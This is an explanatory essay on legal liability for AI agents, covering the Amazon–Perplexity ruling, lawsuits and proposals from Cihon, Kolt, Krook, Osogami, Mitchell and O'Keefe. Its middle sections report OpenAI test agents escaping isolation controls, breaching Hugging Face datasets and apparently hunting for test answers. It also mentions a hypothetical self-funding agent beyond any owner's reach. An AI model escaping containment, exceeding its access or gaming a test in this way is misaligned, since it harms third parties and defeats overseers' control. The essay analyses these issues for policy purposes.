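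On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Based on how the software works, it held that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly. California's computer crime statute defines access more broadly, but the court expected Amazon's claim under it to fail for the same reason.

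Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win, and sent the case back to the district court. The law firm ZwillGen points out that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss. Amazon can also try other claims, such as breach of its terms of service.

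The ruling gives developers a modest incentive to keep users involved. As Cooley notes, the court left open whether a developer could be liable if its agent were more autonomous or under its closer control. But the easiest way for developers to avoid liability is to route the agent's traffic through the user's computer, which doesn't require the user to approve any purchases. Because the law concerns access to computers, it rewards a particular network design, which overlaps only partly with oversight.

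### When nobody ordered the act

Perplexity's agent shopped at its users' request, but agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a test.

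Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to carry out the hack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if reports on the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment that includes a confession. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, but explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably does not apply, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not expect a charge under the current statute.

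Ohm's substitution is a good way to show how serious the conduct was, but it changes the legally important fact. American courts can attribute an employee's criminal intent to the employer. They cannot do the same with an AI agent, because it has no intent that the law recognises.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks this excuse works only once. After several such incidents, a company can no longer say that it didn't know what its agents could do. This argument would be strong in a negligence case, where foreseeability is enough. It is weaker under the CFAA, because a company may know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that they are breaking into a particular firm's servers. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

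This requirement can discourage oversight. A manager who sees an intrusion in progress in an agent's logs has the knowledge that a prosecutor must prove, and would have a better defence if they had never looked. The rule against deliberate ignorance limits this advantage, but it doesn't apply to a company that is merely inattentive.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines the problem more systematically, relying largely on English criminal law. He imagines agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. In his first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The table gives his conclusions on who would be criminally liable in each of five scenarios.

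| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | No | No | No | If they knew |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | If they knew or chose not to know |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If they knew or chose not to know |
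| Many agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Of these 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which a person is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. He concludes that the law has a clear "responsibility gap".

The gap is smaller than the count suggests. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are those of the AI agent itself, which current law cannot punish in any scenario. Excluding the agent leaves 15 outcomes, four of them without liability. A crime can also be punished when one participant is innocent. If a user orders a robbery, for example, convicting the user may be enough. The real gap is in the first row, where everyone may be innocent even though the crime took place. The Hugging Face breach is close to that case.

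Krook would fill this gap partly with strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Users and hired people would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Intent would still matter for an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability would remove the legal advantage of staying ignorant, but users could also be punished for acts they had little chance of preventing.

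### Civil suits over the breach

The lawsuits over Hugging Face mostly avoid the problem of criminal intent. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The group wants an injunction that would make OpenAI change how it develops agents, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Part of its case still depends on what OpenAI staff knew, since it alleges that they caused the access knowingly or "in willful blindness", in breach of the state's computer crime statute. The claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair does not require proof of that knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

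California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a suit for unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that the public shares). The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

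No court has yet tested these allegations, but the attorney general is using a general business statute to attack a lack of monitoring, which is very close to what Cihon proposed. The fines alone would not deter OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but the more important demands are that OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged practices and change those practices under a court order.

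Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology. Such an order would block supervised agents as well as unsupervised ones.

In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that such laws work only if an agent has an owner. California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid the bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet might leave nobody to sue. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such a system but considers it possible with current technology.

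## How was the paper received, and how do other proposals differ?

"Chilling autonomy" seems to have had very little influence. The poster was not among the six papers listed in ICML's *Spotlight Paper Presentations* (2024), although one of those also dealt with computer crime law. In it, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney asked whether people who trick a language model into ignoring its instructions violate the CFAA, and concluded, according to Grimmelmann's notes, that it depends on many factors. They were concerned with the legal risk to security researchers, whereas Cihon wanted to put legal pressure on developers.

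The clearest citation of "Chilling autonomy" is a passing one in Cihon's own 2025 study of AutoGen applications. Independent citations are hard to find, and there may be none. Other researchers have cited the AutoGen study as a way to assess an agent's autonomy from its design, so Cihon's work on measurement has drawn more attention than his legal argument. There is no sign that California's attorney general got the idea of using general business law against OpenAI from Cihon.

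### A longer article on the same problem

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), published in the Notre Dame Law Review, covers many of the same issues. None of its 234 footnotes appears to cite Cihon, but the article is a useful test of his argument. Kolt doubts that the traditional ways of controlling people who act for others (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents. A fine can't motivate software that doesn't value money. Many of an agent's failures also come from incompetence, which a penalty wouldn't fix even if the agent cared about being penalized.

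Cihon can accept most of this because his targets are developers, who do respond to fines and lawsuits. Kolt also favours holding developers and operators liable, partly to make them more careful. The two differ more over human oversight. Kolt considers it inadequate on its own, since people would have to check systems designed to outperform them, and thinks relying on it too heavily would defeat the purpose of using agents. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

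Kolt also describes how the law could work against Cihon's proposal. Under agency law, people are less likely to be liable for an agent's wrongs if they have little control over it. Courts do not currently treat software as a legal agent. If they extended this rule to AI unchanged, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less, so the law would discourage oversight instead of autonomy. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Agency law also has a more helpful rule, which makes people liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would make poor oversight itself a reason for liability.

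Liability could also make some agents less safe. If courts held specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones, large companies might stop building specialised agents and leave them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety. A start-up's medical agent, for example, might be less safe than the one a large company would have built.

### Cihon's move from enforcement to standards

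Cihon is now a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he leads industry partnerships and standards development, according to TechCongress. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) names Cihon as the contact for questions. The request is an agency document, so its positions are not necessarily his.

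The request is about security, though it mentions that developers and companies can deploy agents "with little to no human oversight". It covers attacks through the data an agent reads or learns from, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and models that cause security problems by pursuing the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them. The Hugging Face breach, four months after the deadline for comments, looks like an example of this last risk.

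In its request, NIST lists human oversight, such as "approvals for consequential actions", as one type of security control, alongside controls on the model and on the rest of the agent's software. NIST also asks how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and where collaboration with government is most urgent, although that last question is not on the priority list for respondents with little time. None of the 24 questions is about liability, consumer protection or prosecution.

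Cihon and four others wrote NIST's official summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters thought that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They proposed that government provide guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promote standards, among other roles. The responses are weak evidence of whether commenters would support Cihon's earlier argument, because NIST is not a regulator and did not ask them about enforcement.

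In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent digest of over 80 comments, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Cihon also wants to build on what already exists, but he starts with law, while NIST's frameworks are largely guidance on managing risk, and a company that ignores them does not automatically break the law.

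Several companies, including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta, wanted human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes of its actions. Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. The software trade group BSA listed autonomous actions that require oversight as one of the distinctive risks of agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Other respondents had more specific ideas about control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a technical architecture for overseeing agents as they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* is closest to Cihon's subject because it draws on research into legal and institutional ways to maintain appropriate human control.

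So human oversight has broad support in principle. But many respondents sell agents or security products, and trade associations, including BSA, asked for the guidance to remain voluntary. The respondents' support is therefore better evidence of what the industry would accept than of what would work.

### Can a voluntary standard have legal force?

Technical standards describe good practice, but developers can often ignore them without a penalty. Enforcement adds consequences but may leave the details vague. Negligence law, for example, requires reasonable care without specifying when an AI agent that controls heating should ask before it turns off a boiler.

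A standard could supply that detail. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases, and to influence government contracts and insurance. An article in the National Law Review describes voluntary NIST standards similarly becoming market expectations. If a standard recommended human approval before an agent shuts off heating in freezing weather, the tenant with the ruined furniture would have a much easier case against a developer who left out that step. The developer would then expect to pay for a larger share of the harm, even without new legislation.

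A weak standard could have the opposite effect. Following a recognised standard is usually evidence of reasonable care, though not a complete defence. If any confirmation prompt satisfied the standard, developers could cite compliance as evidence of care even when their users approve everything without reading.

There is also a risk to competition. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance designed for the largest cloud companies could shut out small firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't consider this a major problem yet, because no single layer of the industry is concentrated enough for one company to dictate the framework. They worry more about the choice of a technical design, such as a system for verifying agents' identities. If NIST adopted one company's design, every other firm would have to make its products work with it.

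### Regulating agents by how autonomously they operate

Takayuki Osogami, a computer scientist, argues for new rules in the 2025 position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. Existing rules often treat the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for its danger. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that an agent's capabilities can come largely from computation it performs while working on a task. He wants regulators to consider the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own.

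Osogami disagrees with Cihon about whether existing law is an adequate place to start. His best argument is that compensation comes too late for irreversible catastrophes, including human extinction. Liability also deters poorly when the possible harm is much greater than the developer's wealth. A developer worth $10 billion whose agent caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of the harm. In the shopping example, the developer had to bear about 53% of the harm before confirmation was worth its cost. This is a serious problem for relying on lawsuits, but less so for Cihon's approach, which also includes AI laws that impose duties in advance.

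The main difficulty is choosing a measure that tracks danger. An agent might take hundreds of steps to average the speeds of fruit flies, but it could delete a company's only copy of its customer records in a single step. Developers could also break up a long sequence with prompts that users approve automatically. The taxonomy of autonomy proposed by interface is less affected by this problem because it is meant to guide courts and insurers, who can examine what happened in a particular case. A regulator setting a general limit would have to choose the right measure beforehand.

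### Not building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI systems by how much control people give up, from models that only process text to agents that write and run their own code without preset limits. They argue mainly that the risks to people increase with a system's autonomy, and conclude that the most autonomous kind should not be developed.

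Cihon would let legal risk discourage such agents, but a developer could still accept the risk and build one. Mitchell and colleagues think developers should not have that option. A strict rule against building such agents makes sense if nobody can reliably estimate the risk. An agent that can write any program can also take actions its developer never considered, so neither the developer nor an insurer can estimate the possible damage with much confidence. The campaign against autonomous weapons is a precedent for this kind of demand, and Human Rights Watch joined it with a 2012 report calling for a ban.

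But it is hard to say where full autonomy begins. At least five of the ten applications in the AutoGen study could run arbitrary code and never consulted the user. Some of them might still not count as fully autonomous if their developers had limited the number of steps or isolated them from the host machine. A ban that defined full autonomy narrowly would not cover most products, but a broader definition could prohibit ordinary open-source tools. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone with the source code could remove a requirement for human approval by changing a setting.

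In a later paper with Passi, Mitchell and Ghosh argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. If they are right, stopping short of full autonomy will not be enough to keep people in control.

### Making agents obey the law themselves

O'Keefe and colleagues' *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. It mainly covers high-stakes settings, such as government, and important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read laws and reason about them. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, which would be a major change in the law.

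Cihon wants the law to make developers keep people in a position to stop an agent, while O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to stop itself. The large practical advantage of their approach is that the agent can refuse before any harm occurs, without an overseer having to read 90 messages first. It could also prevent some of the cases in which nobody is criminally liable. In Krook's pyramid-scheme scenario, a law-following agent would recognise the scheme as illegal and look for another way to make money.

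The main difficulty is getting the agent to obey reliably. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents to the NIST request explicitly rejected treating the assumption that "the model will refuse" as a security control. The Foundation for American Innovation and CSET cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Many respondents therefore wanted at least one fixed safeguard outside the model, such as software that blocks certain payments regardless of the agent's output.

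The law can also be unclear. During Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an agent told to obey the CFAA would have had to guess whether the district court or the appeals court was right. An agent that refused whenever the law was uncertain would also block many lawful purchases.

Giving agents legal duties would not remove the need to enforce the law against people, either. As Kolt points out, it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter an AI agent, so a person or company would still have to be penalized for building one that breaks the law. An agent can also obey every law and still make mistakes, such as buying the wrong shoes.
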